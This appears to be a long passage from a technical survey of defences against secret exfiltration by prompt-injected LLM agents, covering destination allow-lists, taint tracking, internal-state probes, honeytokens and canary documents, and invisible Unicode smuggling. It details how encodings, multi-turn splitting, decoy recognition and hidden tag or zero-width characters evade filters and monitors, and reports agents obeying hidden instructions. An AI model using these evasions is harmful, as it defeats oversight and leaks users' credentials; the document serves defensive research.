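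A filter that classifies text by meaning can recognise some simple encodings without decoding them. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on 371 samples of stolen data in a model's output. Fewer than 30% got past the filter in plain text, reversed or in ROT13, but 94% did when the data resembled ordinary system identifiers. The study concerned malicious code shipped with a model, not planted instructions, but such data would also be hard to spot among the many harmless identifiers that agents send.

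Techzine reported that a researcher got four Base64-encoded credentials past the secret scanner for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. GitHub says this scanner checks the code the agent writes. The credentials reportedly left through an ordinary code upload, which the agent's network firewall allowed.

### Checking where data goes

A destination allow-list is a fixed list of the only addresses to which an agent may send data. The check compares the host in each call with the list and ignores the content, so encoding the secret or splitting it across several calls makes no difference. Rahman and Kim give its leakage as 0% by construction, meaning that the figure follows from the rule and was not measured.

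An agent restricted to a closed list of hosts cannot send anything to an unlisted host, even a legitimate one. This may not matter for an agent that files expense reports in one system, but an agent that researches suppliers has to open sites that nobody listed in advance. Rahman and Kim did not measure how often real tasks need only the listed hosts.

A permitted host can also pass data on to an attacker. Software developer and blogger Willison points out that the default list of permitted hosts in Google's coding agent Antigravity included a site where anyone can record incoming requests. The Copilot leak also went through a permitted channel. According to AINews, OpenAI considers a list of reputable sites insufficient because many of them redirect visitors to other addresses.

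The fetching tool can also leak a secret, because the site that receives a request can log the whole address, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes. OpenAI responded by approving whole addresses instead of hosts. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* explains that ChatGPT opens addresses that OpenAI's crawler has already found on the web, and treats newly built ones as unsafe. This prevents secrets from being written into the address, because an address that was public before the conversation began can't contain the conversation's secrets.

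Even if an agent can open only approved addresses, its choice among them can leak information. If an attacker can see which of N addresses the agent opens, each request reveals up to log2 N bits. A random 40-character key from a 64-character alphabet contains 240 bits, so with 1,000 addresses, about 24 requests could leak it. A press report, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, describes an attack called ZombieAgent that got data past an earlier address check one character at a time. OpenAI then tightened the rules for links that come from emails. Embrace The Red says attacks have become more complex but does not consider the problem solved.

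### Separating the page from the secret

Another defence keeps the secret away from anything the attacker can influence. Rahman and Kim split the agent into a planner, which chose the tool call without seeing the page, and a reader, which summarised the page without access to the secret. A planted instruction can still distort the summary, but the reader has no secret to encode and the planner never receives the instruction.

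With the split, Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model than GPT-4o, leaked the secret in none of 80 trials of the reworded attacks, compared with 21.2% for the undefended agent. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist planted instructions, leaked it in 32.5%, although it blocked a standard injection in all 20 control trials. Its training therefore failed to stop the reworded attacks, but its higher leak rate than the undefended agent's may be due to chance, because repeated runs in the study differed by as much as 13 percentage points.

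The split also scored 0% on the held-out encodings, but this isn't evidence that the defence works, because the undefended Llama agent scored 0% too. The paper reports no leaks in 100 trials of the openly worded attacks, but it also mentions one slip by the planner in 100.

The 90% utility figure means 9 of 10 summaries of clean pages named the page's main subjects. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98%. The task also suited the method, because a planner can ask for a summary without knowing what the page says. But if a page lists the steps needed to fix a server, a planner that cannot read it cannot choose the next step. Rahman and Kim expect larger losses on tasks like this.

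Keeping keys out of the model, as in the product that Kenney and colleagues describe, avoids some of these losses. The agent can read the page and plan freely because it has no key to send. But this works only for credentials that separate software can insert into a call, not for confidential documents that the agent has to read.

### Following the secret from its source

Rahman and Kim propose taint tracking for agents that can't be limited to a fixed list of destinations. Software would label the secret when it enters the context and refuse to send any output derived from it to an untrusted host. A reversed token would carry the same label as the original, so the software could block it without detecting the reversal.

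They did not build or test this, and the difficulty is deciding what counts as derived. A model works from its whole context, and the integration layer has no way to detect which parts affected a given word. If the software labels everything the model writes after receiving the token, the summary in the running example also carries the label, and the agent can't post it anywhere. If the software labels less, it has to guess from the text what came from the token. Zhang and colleagues' system relies on this kind of comparison, with the weakness noted earlier.

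OpenAI has deployed a check with a similar aim, called Safe Url. OpenAI says it detects when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party, then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. This is easier than full taint tracking because the feature only has to judge whether a URL could contain private information. It burdens users, who have to answer the confirmation requests, and hinders tasks that need a newly built URL.

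Checking the incoming page can also avoid the encoding problem. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini whether each page contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 pages with reworded attacks, all 30 that asked for the held-out encodings, and none of the clean pages. An attack page has to contain instructions for the model, and in this test they were readable even when the output would be encoded. But the prompt described the attacks used in the test, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to disguise the instructions.

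### Reading the model's internals

If the text hides the secret, a monitor can look for signs that the model is encoding something. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers that open-weight models compute while writing. They tested the probe on each of nine families of encoding, from letter substitution to messages hidden through word choice, after training it on the other eight. Its average AUROC was between 0.975 and 1.000 across eight models, which suggests that the models represent different encodings in a similar way.

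The abstract compares an AUROC of 0.918 for the full monitor with 0.518 for output-only detection, which is barely better than guessing. The 0.518 comes from using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Elsewhere, the paper reports that figure for a different set of attacks, on which just measuring the share of digits in the output gave an AUROC of 0.874.

| Test on Qwen-2.5 7B | Detectors that read text | Monitor of internals |
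|---|---|---|
| Encoding families absent from training | 0.846 on average for a trained classifier, 0.295 on its worst family | 0.997 |
| Injected requests for eight common encodings | 0.518 for perplexity, 0.874 for share of digits | 0.969 |
| 126 agent scenarios | – | 0.918 |

The trained text classifier ranked harmless text above encoded text more often than not on one family of encodings, but its average performance was much higher. An attacker can choose an encoding on which detection fails, so the worst case matters more than the average.

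The 126 agent scenarios consisted of 81 attacks and 45 harmless tasks. Qwen refused 27 of the attacks and carried out the other 54. The probe caught 31 of those 54 as they ran. Most of the 23 it missed asked the agent to do the encoding with a tool, so there was no encoding inside the model for the probe to detect.

Revankar and colleagues therefore added a reading just before the model starts to write. At that point the probe's score averaged 0.11 for the attacks and 0.62 for the harmless tasks, so they treated a low score as a warning sign. This reading caught 19 of the 23 attacks that the probe had missed. In a separate set of 40 prompts, the signal persisted when the harmful and harmless prompts had the same credentials and the same ending.

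With both readings, the monitor flagged 76% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. That rate is far too high when leaks are rare. In the earlier example, with 10 leaks among a million calls, it would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day.

False alarms also depend heavily on the model. On 46 harmless tasks involving encodings, such as explaining Base64, the probe flagged none for Qwen-2.5 7B, 18.8% for Mistral 7B and all for Phi-3.5. Including such tasks in the data used to set the threshold reduced Mistral's rate to below 5%. Even Qwen's result is uncertain, because in another test five harmless explanations of encodings had an average score of 0.72, above the alarm threshold of 0.307.

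The evidence on attackers who know about the monitor is limited. Only 6 of 120 adapted prompts produced a correctly encoded leak. All 6 raised an alarm, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as 39%. At a higher threshold meant to reduce false alarms, the monitor missed 3 of the 6. In those three cases the encoding had left the credential unchanged, so a literal search would have found it. An operator would need to run both the monitor and a literal search.

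Chauhan and Revankar's probe, described earlier, measures how far the model's internal state differs from its state on harmless prompts, at positions after both the secret and the request. Its AUROC was 0.998, and it stayed accurate on encodings it was not trained on. The two papers share authors and use some of the same models, so neither independently confirms the other. Both probes need access to the model's internals, which most integration layers don't have.

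### Secrets released over many turns

An attacker can also ask for a secret in small pieces. A check that matches runs of eight characters misses shorter pieces, and a check that examines each message separately cannot combine them. A guard can join recent messages to the same destination before searching them, but this works only if the pieces are unencoded and arrive in a recognisable order. Rahman and Kim's agent took only one action, so they did not test their guards against this attack.

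Chauhan and Revankar instead gave each turn a leakage score and added up the scores over the conversation. A trained model, the critic, receives the agent's reply, the real secret context and 16 decoys. It divides its confidence among the 17 according to how well each one fits the reply. If it assigns a share q to the real one, the score for the turn is:

score = log2 17 + log2 q

If the reply reveals nothing, the critic should do no better than chance, so q is 1/17 and the score is 0. If the critic is certain, q is 1 and the score is log2 17, or about 4.09 bits, which is the maximum for a single turn even if the reply contains the entire secret. The software starts removing suspicious text when the total reaches 9 bits and blocks the reply at 10.

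Two turns can contribute at most 8.18 bits, so a leak that finishes in two turns never triggers a response. The per-turn cap also prevents the score from measuring how much the attacker has learned. One random character from a 64-character alphabet carries 6 bits, which is above the cap, and a 40-character key carries 240. Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge that the score cannot guarantee a limit on leakage, and leave large single-turn leaks to their other detectors.

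They tested it on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, with four to eight attack turns in each. It detected 90% of the attacks, on average at turn 9. With 50 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 79% to 96%. In the conversations it missed, the attack came early and the session ended before the total reached the threshold. Searching for the secret in each reply detected none of the attacks, LlamaGuard detected 12%, and a baseline that relied on planted credentials (see the next section) detected 6%.

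The paper also reports no false blocks, but it describes only conversations that contained attacks. False alarms are a particular concern for a running total because small errors add up. If harmless turns scored 0.1 bits on average, a conversation would reach the limit after 100 turns, but the test conversations had only 20. Resetting the total periodically would prevent this, but it would also help an attacker who leaks the secret slowly. The prototype already starts from zero in each new conversation, so an attacker who can open several sessions can spread the leak across them unless the operator carries the score over.

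## Planted credentials and fake tools

A planted credential, also called a honeytoken or canary, is a fake secret with no legitimate use. In the running example, the operator could add a fake API token to the agent's context. If that token appears in a call to the posting tool, something has gone wrong. Similarly, the agent program can offer the model a fake tool that no user's request would need, and raise an alarm if the model calls it.

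The idea is older than LLMs. *PHANTOM* (2026), which describes a generator of decoys tailored to an organisation, credits Spitzner with formalising it for fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Juels and Rivest later proposed honeywords, decoy passwords stored beside the real ones. If a thief cracks a stolen password file and logs in with a honeyword, the login reveals the theft.

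### What can set off a decoy

A scanner that identifies keys by their format flags some harmless strings, but a planted credential can be matched exactly because its value is known in advance. If the value is 40 random characters from a 64-character alphabet, another string generated the same way has about a 1 in 10^72 chance of matching it, so look-alikes cause practically no false alarms. False alarms come from harmless events that involve the decoy itself, and their number depends on which events trigger the alarm.

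Alerting when an agent reads a decoy password causes the most false alarms, because an agent that summarises a configuration file reads every line, including the fake password. Alerting only when the agent sends the decoy somewhere removes many of these false alarms, but the agent may still quote the password in its summary or copy the whole file to a backup. Alerting only when someone tries to log in with the decoy removes most of the rest.

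Planted web addresses are especially prone to false alarms, according to *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, because people click them, and build systems and document indexers fetch any address they find. The guide also suggests listing a fake MCP server in an agent's configuration. The owner has to disable that entry for the agent, or the agent may connect to the server and set off the alarm.

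An LLM agent doing legitimate work may also try to use a decoy credential. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock records service and let small LLM agents attack it while another agent did legitimate work. A debug page in the service displayed a planted key. In one run, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt, but it opened the debug page, used the planted key instead and lost its access. In another run, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the planted key but didn't use it. Two runs can't show how often this happens, but they undermine the assumption that only attackers use decoys. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence of an attack, and responding with a reversible measure, such as the experiment's 15-minute block.

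### The chance that an attacker picks a decoy

Chauhan and Revankar give a simple model of detection. Suppose the agent's context contains m real credentials and k planted ones, and an attacker who can't tell them apart leaks one at random. The detector misses a leaked decoy with probability β. The chance of detection is then:

P(detect) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

With two real credentials, six decoys and a miss rate of 10%, the chance of detecting a theft is 6/8 × 0.9 = 67.5%. In another 7.5% of cases, the attacker takes a decoy and the detector misses it, which does no direct harm. In the remaining 25%, the attacker takes a real credential and the decoys give no warning. Every detected theft in this model is the theft of a decoy, so the decoys help by diverting the attacker as well as by raising the alarm.

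Adding decoys has diminishing returns. Eighteen decoys would raise the chance of detection to 81%, and no number could raise it above 90%, because the detector misses one leaked decoy in ten. An attacker who takes more than one credential is easier to detect. Two random picks from the original eight credentials include at least one decoy 27 times in 28. If the attacker encodes both in the same way, so that the detector catches both or neither, the chance of detection is about 87%.

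The factor k/(m + k) applies only if the attacker has no clue about which credentials are real. A configuration file may label one of them as the production key, or the conversation may show which one worked in an earlier call. An attacker who can use that clue never picks a decoy, so the first factor and the chance of detection are both zero, however many decoys there are. Chauhan and Revankar treat such clues as deployment errors outside their model. But if the agent has to choose the working credential itself, it needs some clue, and planted instructions can refer to the same one.

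Their prototype avoids this by storing the credentials that tools use separately and leaving the visible ones unlabelled. An operator can go further and remove every real key from the model's context, as in the product that Kenney and colleagues describe. Then m is 0, the first factor is 1, and any credential the model leaks is a decoy.

Placement also affects what an attacker picks. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, the debug page leaked a real key and the decoys were elsewhere. In two sessions, one for each decoy layout, a model with 9.7 billion parameters took the real key and never requested a decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a planted one. A smaller model used the planted key in 19 of 20 sessions and was cut off each time. It exported no records in any of the 20, but it also exported none in 20 sessions where Ghifiardi had removed the debug page instead, so the planted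 key helped detect the attacker but did not measurably help prevent exports.

Tests by vendors are more favourable to decoys. In Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (2026), an attack framework touched a decoy in all 59 runs in an Amazon cloud environment, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and chose where to place the ones in this test.

### Making decoys realistic

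An attacker can also recognise a decoy by its form, such as a reused prefix or an invalid checksum. Chauhan and Revankar generate decoys with a bigram model, which records how often one character follows another in real credentials of one format. It uses those frequencies to build a string one character at a time. Because each choice depends only on the previous character, the model can't calculate a checksum over the whole key. Formats that include a checksum would need a separate step to add it.

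A model trained on real credentials could reveal some of them, so Chauhan and Revankar add random noise to the counts. The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much any single credential can affect the finished model. Differential privacy does not ensure that the decoys look real, so they also compared decoys with real credentials on entropy, character pairs, format and runs of digits, and trained a small neural network to tell the two apart. An attacker might still identify decoys with a test they did not try.

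An attacker can also recognise a decoy by where it is hidden. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* warns that researchers have catalogued recognisable features of decoys from one popular hosted service. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent that correctly identified honeypots (whole decoy systems) in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, and in 19% when it didn't.

### Setting the alarm threshold

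A search for an exact decoy needs no threshold, but a detector that scores partial or altered copies does. Chauhan and Revankar set this threshold by split conformal calibration. They choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, run the detector on n held-out harmless outputs, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 outputs and α = 1%, it is the 990th score. A new harmless output then exceeds the threshold at most 1% of the time, provided it comes from the same mix of traffic as the calibration set.

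Guaranteeing a very low false-positive rate requires a very large calibration set. The earlier example of rare leaks called for a rate of about 0.0009%, and an operator would need about 111,000 harmless outputs to guarantee it. The guarantee would also no longer hold once users gave the agent new kinds of task.

In a small test, calibration raised the share of harmless outputs below the detector's threshold from 98.4% to 99.8%, against a target of 99%. When a single decoy leaked, the detector caught it 99% of the time. On a broader set of single-turn attacks, searching the output for decoys detected 30% of attacks, with no false alarms. The missed attacks include those that never touched a decoy and those that leaked one in a form the detector could not recognise. Adding a filter on incoming text raised detection to 82%, but the filter had a 15% false-positive rate.

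### AgentShield

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, combined decoys with a stricter check on tool arguments. Their software inspects each tool call before it runs and looks for three things:

- a call to one of three fake tools, which do nothing except return an error
- one of five planted credentials in the arguments, such as a fake API key or admin password
- an argument that is not on an allow-list, such as an unknown bank account or email domain

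They gave the fake tools openly malicious names, including "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", so that an agent doing normal work would not call them by mistake. But a hijacked agent may have no reason to call them either. If the planted instructions tell it to email a contact list to a stranger, it can use the ordinary email tool. More plausible names might attract more hijacked agents, but also more legitimate ones, as Ghifiardi's planted key did. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a similar open-source detector with five default fake-tool names, which operators can replace with their own.

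Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, messaging, travel and office work. They wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. The main test used 128 of the prompts in each of the four environments, or 512 runs for each of the four models tested. The other 48 prompts were adaptive attacks, written with varying knowledge of the defence. Newer models have since replaced all four.

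| Model | Runs flagged, main test | Fake-tool alarms | Allow-list alarms | Successful adaptive attacks | Of those, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 | 17 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 | 24 | 2 |

The share of runs flagged is low partly because the models ignored most of the attacks. Rassul and Rashid report that AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini obeyed (90.7%) and all 125 that GPT-5-mini obeyed. These counts conflict with the paper's attack success rates without any defence, which are 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini and zero for GPT-5-mini, or about 51 successes and none in 512 runs. The two results must define success differently. If the larger counts include runs in which the agent set off an alarm without achieving the attacker's goal, the detection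 rate is high partly because of how success is defined.

The allow-list produced 458 of the 540 alarms in the table, about 85%. The planted credentials produced none in the main test because the simulated agents never opened the files that contained them. The results therefore mainly support checking arguments against an allow-list and only weakly support using decoys.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, which puts the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 0.79%. The runs were 97 tasks repeated five times, all on GPT-4o-mini, and counting each task once raises the limit to 3.8%. The result also depends on an allow-list that covered everything the benchmark's tasks needed. An operator would have to build such a list for each deployment.

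AgentShield does not analyze the attack's text, so it works in any language the agent understands. A text classifier from ProtectAI wrongly flagged 2.1% of harmless English prompts but 97.5% of harmless Kurdish ones. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had no false alarms but caught only about 1% of attacks in any language. On GPT-4o-mini, AgentShield flagged 34.4% of Kurdish attacks and 45.3% of English ones. These rates cover all attempted attacks, including those the model did not follow, so the Kurdish rate may be lower because the model followed fewer of the Kurdish attacks.

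In the adaptive test, some attackers knew only that a defence existed, some knew the names of the fake tools, and some knew all three checks in full. AgentShield missed 7 of the 84 attacks that succeeded. Some of the missed attacks used account numbers formatted differently from those on the allow-list, and the rest put stolen credentials in a field that the software did not check. Normalising account numbers and checking every field would close both gaps.

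Rassul and Rashid emphasise that no attack evaded detection on the two commercial models. This result is based on 43 successful attacks, all on GPT-4o-mini, so the true miss rate could be as high as 8%. Some of the attacks were also poor tests of evasion. One of their examples tells the agent to run a fake tool by name, which sets off the alarm. They conclude that warning an agent about the fake tools does not reliably stop it from calling them, because agents still did so 87 times. However, that total covers the whole adaptive test, including attacks that gave no warning.

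AgentShield cannot detect an attack that uses only approved tools, permitted values and approved recipients, such as emailing private data to an existing contact. Rassul and Rashid also used the fake-tool calls as labelled examples to train a classifier of tool-use patterns, which a later section covers.

### Canary documents

A whole document can act as a decoy if it carries a hidden identifier. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, designed such documents to detect thieves who submit stolen files to an AI service for analysis. A filter at the service, or in a proxy in front of it, searches text for the identifier before the text reaches the model.

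They hid the identifier in up to four layers: unusual space characters, zero-width characters, Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and word choice. For the word-choice layer, GPT-2, a small language model, writes the document, and the identifier determines which of the likely next tokens it uses. The decoder runs the same model over the text and recovers the identifier from those choices. It needs the exact text, because a missing character can change how the model divides the rest of the text into tokens.

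The filter raises an alarm if it recovers the identifier from any layer. Raz and colleagues tested 100 documents per combination against increasingly destructive changes.

| Layers | Copying and pasting | Standard clean-up | Targeted removal | All three in sequence | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces, zero-width characters, look-alike letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zero-width characters, look-alike letters, word choice | 99% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 0% |
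| All four | 98% | 98% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

Adding the spaces layer to the second combination cut recovery under targeted removal from 97% to 0%. Targeted removal deletes zero-width characters, converts look-alike letters back to Latin ones and then deletes everything outside basic ASCII. Without the spaces layer, this restores the text GPT-2 wrote, so the decoder can read the word choices. When the layer is present, the last step also deletes its unusual spaces, which runs words together and makes the decoder fail.

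Recovery returned to 96% when standard clean-up came first, because clean-up replaces the unusual spaces with ordinary ones, but an attacker can skip that step. Adding a layer can therefore weaken a canary document unless the decoder can undo that layer exactly. No combination survived paraphrasing by an LLM.

The decoders found no valid identifier in 800 trials on unmarked documents, which for practical purposes rules out chance matches. A match can still be harmless, because Raz and colleagues also mark real documents that employees have reasons to use. A match on one of these proves that someone submitted it, but not that they did so improperly.

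They also ran LLM-driven ransomware on a machine with 288 files, two of them canaries. In one run with each of the first two combinations, the proxy blocked the ransomware when it submitted a canary's unaltered text for analysis, before it encrypted any files. The method works only if the thief uses a service that runs the filter, so a thief who runs a model locally avoids it.

### Late alarms and altered decoys

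If the agent in the running example tries to post a fake token, a check on the posting tool's arguments can stop the call. An alarm triggered by someone using the token sounds only after the token has leaked. The blog post *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes thieves who took 53 planted Amazon keys from decoy servers and tried them within ten seconds of each theft. The servers' owner learned of the thefts almost at once, but the thieves could have used a real key just as quickly if one had been in the same file as the planted keys.

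Software can react faster than a person. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, software blocked the attacker within about 0.3 seconds of a login to a decoy service. When the alarm was triggered by agents using a planted key, the block came 39 to 59 seconds after they received the key.

Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) proposes combining decoys with inference hooks to stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes. An inference hook lets an organisation allow or deny each request before the model runs (Levi, *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks*, 2026). A hook could stop an agent as soon as a decoy entered its context, but it would also stop an agent that was only summarising a configuration file containing a decoy.

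Tracebit tested decoys containing text that disrupts an attack by triggering the safety refusals of the attacker's model (Help Net Security, *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, 2026). In 152 runs with five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacking agents reached at least one goal in 91% of runs without these decoys and 15% with them. The test did not cover models with their safety training removed. A legitimate agent that read such a decoy might also stop working.

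Encoding hides decoys from a search as easily as it hides real secrets. If the attacker always uses an encoding that the detector can't undo, β is 1 and the chance of detection is zero for any number of decoys. An alarm at the service where the credential would be used avoids this problem, because the attacker has to decode the credential before trying it.

Such an alarm can also reveal thefts beyond the integration layer. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets and says that attackers used some of the secrets after obtaining them at three AI providers. A customer's own checks could not have detected those thefts, because the prompts had already reached their intended providers.

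## Invisible Unicode characters

In the running example, the planted instruction is ordinary text, so a person who read the whole web page would notice it. An attacker can also write the instruction in characters that a browser doesn't display. The page then looks harmless, but the agent fetches the stored text and passes the hidden characters to the model with the rest. Invisible characters can also split a word or a key so that a scanner searching for it doesn't find it.

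Invisible characters are easier to find than a leaked password because the Unicode standard lists every one of them. It is harder to tell an attack from their ordinary use in Persian, Sinhala and emoji, and to remove them at the right point in the process.

### What a person sees and what a model receives

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. Capital A is U+0041. Computers store text as a sequence of code points, which people and models receive in different ways.

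To render text for a person, software finds a shape for each code point in a font and draws it. Some code points have no shape of their own and tell the software how to treat the characters beside them, for instance whether two Arabic letters should join. Unicode classes most of these as default ignorable, so a program that doesn't support one normally draws nothing for it.

A model's tokeniser converts the stored text directly into tokens, usually giving a common word one token and splitting a rare character into several. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, counted the tokens for 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. GPT-4's tokeniser split 92% of them into four tokens each, and Llama 3.1's split 91% into three, so one invisible character can take up more of the model's input than a whole word.

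In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) put invisible characters to a benign use, marking documents so that the owners can later test whether someone trained a model on them. They tried 130 invisible characters on ten tokenisers. Only the tokeniser for T5-small, an old and small model, ignored any of them, and it ignored six. A high token count is a poor sign of invisible characters, because emojis often take several tokens each too.

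Hidden characters also survive most of the steps between a source and the model. Li and colleagues recovered all 130 test characters when they copied text from LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. PDF files preserved at most 20, depending on the font and the viewer. When asked to repeat typed text, DeepSeek and Le Chat returned all 130 characters, but ChatGPT returned only 32. ChatGPT may have filtered out the rest or copied the text badly, and this test can't fully distinguish the two. Unicode has 97 assigned tag characters, described below. If the test set included all of them, a filter that removed only tag characters would leave 33. ChatGPT returned 33 from an uploaded document, which is consistent with such a filter but doesn't prove there is one.

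### The main families

| Family | Code points | Ordinary purpose | Use for hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | U+E0000–U+E007F | Region codes in flag emojis | An invisible copy of each ASCII character |
| Zero-width characters | U+200B–U+200D, U+2060–U+2064, U+FEFF | Joining letters, line breaks, mathematical notation | Two characters stand for 0 and 1 |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF | Choosing between versions of a character | 256 selectors, one for each value of a byte |
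| Bidirectional controls | U+061C, U+200E–U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | Mixing right-to-left and left-to-right text | Showing text in a different order from the stored one |

The Tags block mirrors ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, so text hidden in tag characters needs only one invisible character per letter. Binary encodings need more. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* describes one that uses two invisible mathematical operators to represent 0 and 1, so capital A (01000001) takes eight characters. This method can carry any data and works with almost any pair of invisible characters. A scanner that looks only for zero-width spaces would miss the mathematical operators.

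Variation selectors normally follow a character and change its appearance, for example from a plain tick to a coloured one. After an ordinary letter they usually have no visible effect. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so each selector can encode one byte of any file.

Bidirectional controls leave text visible but can change the order in which it is displayed. If the right-to-left override U+202E comes before the letters "abc", the screen shows "cba" but the model still receives "abc". This matters most when a person has to approve a command, because the command on the screen may differ from the one that runs. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) cites work by Boucher and Anderson, who used these controls to make source code look different from what a computer executes.

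### Decoding two letters

Suppose a file shows the word "OK" and nothing else. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* describes a short script that prints the number and name of every character in a file. Run on this file, such a script would list four characters:

| Code point | Unicode name | After subtracting E0000 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+004F | LATIN CAPITAL LETTER O | – | O |
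| U+004B | LATIN CAPITAL LETTER K | – | K |
| U+E0048 | TAG LATIN CAPITAL LETTER H | 48 | H |
| U+E0069 | TAG LATIN SMALL LETTER I | 69 | i |

The hidden text is "Hi". Each tag character's code point is that of the matching ASCII character plus hexadecimal E0000, so subtracting E0000 recovers the message.

In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, the two hidden letters are F3 A0 81 88 and F3 A0 81 A9, which differ only in the last byte. A tokeniser that breaks rare characters into bytes preserves this difference, so a model can in principle learn which hidden character matches which letter.

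The characters are sometimes visible. Several readers opened Language Log's sample file and saw rows of accented letters and symbols because their browsers had guessed the wrong encoding.

### Whether models follow hidden text

In January 2024, the researcher Riley Goodside showed that pasted text with instructions in tag characters could make ChatGPT call its image generator, DALL-E. A few days later, Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published a tool that encodes and decodes such text. In his post *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, he advised developers to filter tag characters from both prompts and responses, and warned that a person who reviews or forwards a message may approve instructions they cannot see.

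Graves tested how readily later models follow hidden instructions. Each prompt contained one of 30 trivia questions and a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer, such as "Reply VIOLET". Graves hid the instruction either in tag characters or in a binary code of two zero-width characters. In some runs the model could execute Python code, which makes decoding a simple programming task. The test covered five models and produced 8,308 outputs.

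The prompts also differed in how much help they gave. In one condition, the model received no hint that the text contained anything hidden. In another, the system prompt named the code points but not the decoding rule. Two other conditions included the full rule, and one of these used a hidden message that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

| Model | Followed hidden text, no code tool | Followed hidden text, with code tool |
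|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page. Three of the four conditions included a hint, so a model that obeyed every prompt with a hint and none without would score about 75%, close to Sonnet's 71.2%. Without hints, compliance was between 0% and 11% with the code tool and at most 1.1% without it. A later ranking in the paper, labelled tools-on, gives Sonnet 47.4%. This is between the figures in the two columns, so the ranking probably pools them.

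An attacker who controls only a web page cannot add a hint to the system prompt. They could put decoding instructions in the page's visible text, but a person or a text filter could then notice them. An attacker who controls a tool's description has an advantage, because the agent program normally passes tool descriptions to the model as part of the model's setup.

The rates without hints are low but not zero. Most combinations of model and condition had about 90 outputs, and a result of 0 in 90 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. An attacker who plants a message on a popular page may reach thousands of agents. But a wrong trivia answer is harmless, and a model might be less willing to obey a hidden request for a token. More hostile wording, which told the model to ignore its previous instructions, lowered compliance for Opus and GPT-5.2 but raised it for Sonnet from 43.7% to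 59.6%, averaged over runs with and without the tool.

The more effective encoding differed by model. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the harmless messages in zero-width characters but almost none in tag characters. Opus followed all of the tag messages and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenisers or training data differ. Alternatively, OpenAI may remove tag characters before the model receives them, since Rehberger reports that a few vendors had added fixes to their APIs. If so, GPT-5.2 might still follow messages in tag characters on a service without such a filter.

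Such fixes may also explain why Graves found that models rarely complied without hints, although Rehberger had described many models as reading tag characters directly. Both companies have since released newer models, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on them. Rehberger expects more capable models to decode these schemes more reliably, so the low rates don't make it safe to leave the characters in place.

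### Finding the characters

The simplest detector compares each code point with a list of ranges, such as the ones in the first table. It is fast and exact, and an attacker cannot evade it by rewording the hidden message. But it detects only the characters on its list, and a list of only Tags and zero-width spaces omits most of the other characters that can hide text.

A broader detector checks each character's Unicode category. Zero-width characters, tag characters and bidirectional controls belong to the category Format. A Format filter misses variation selectors, which belong to a category of combining marks. Filtering out that whole category would damage normal text, because it also contains many ordinary accents. The default-ignorable property is a better basis for detection because it includes variation selectors and characters such as Hangul fillers, which are invisible but classified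 as letters.

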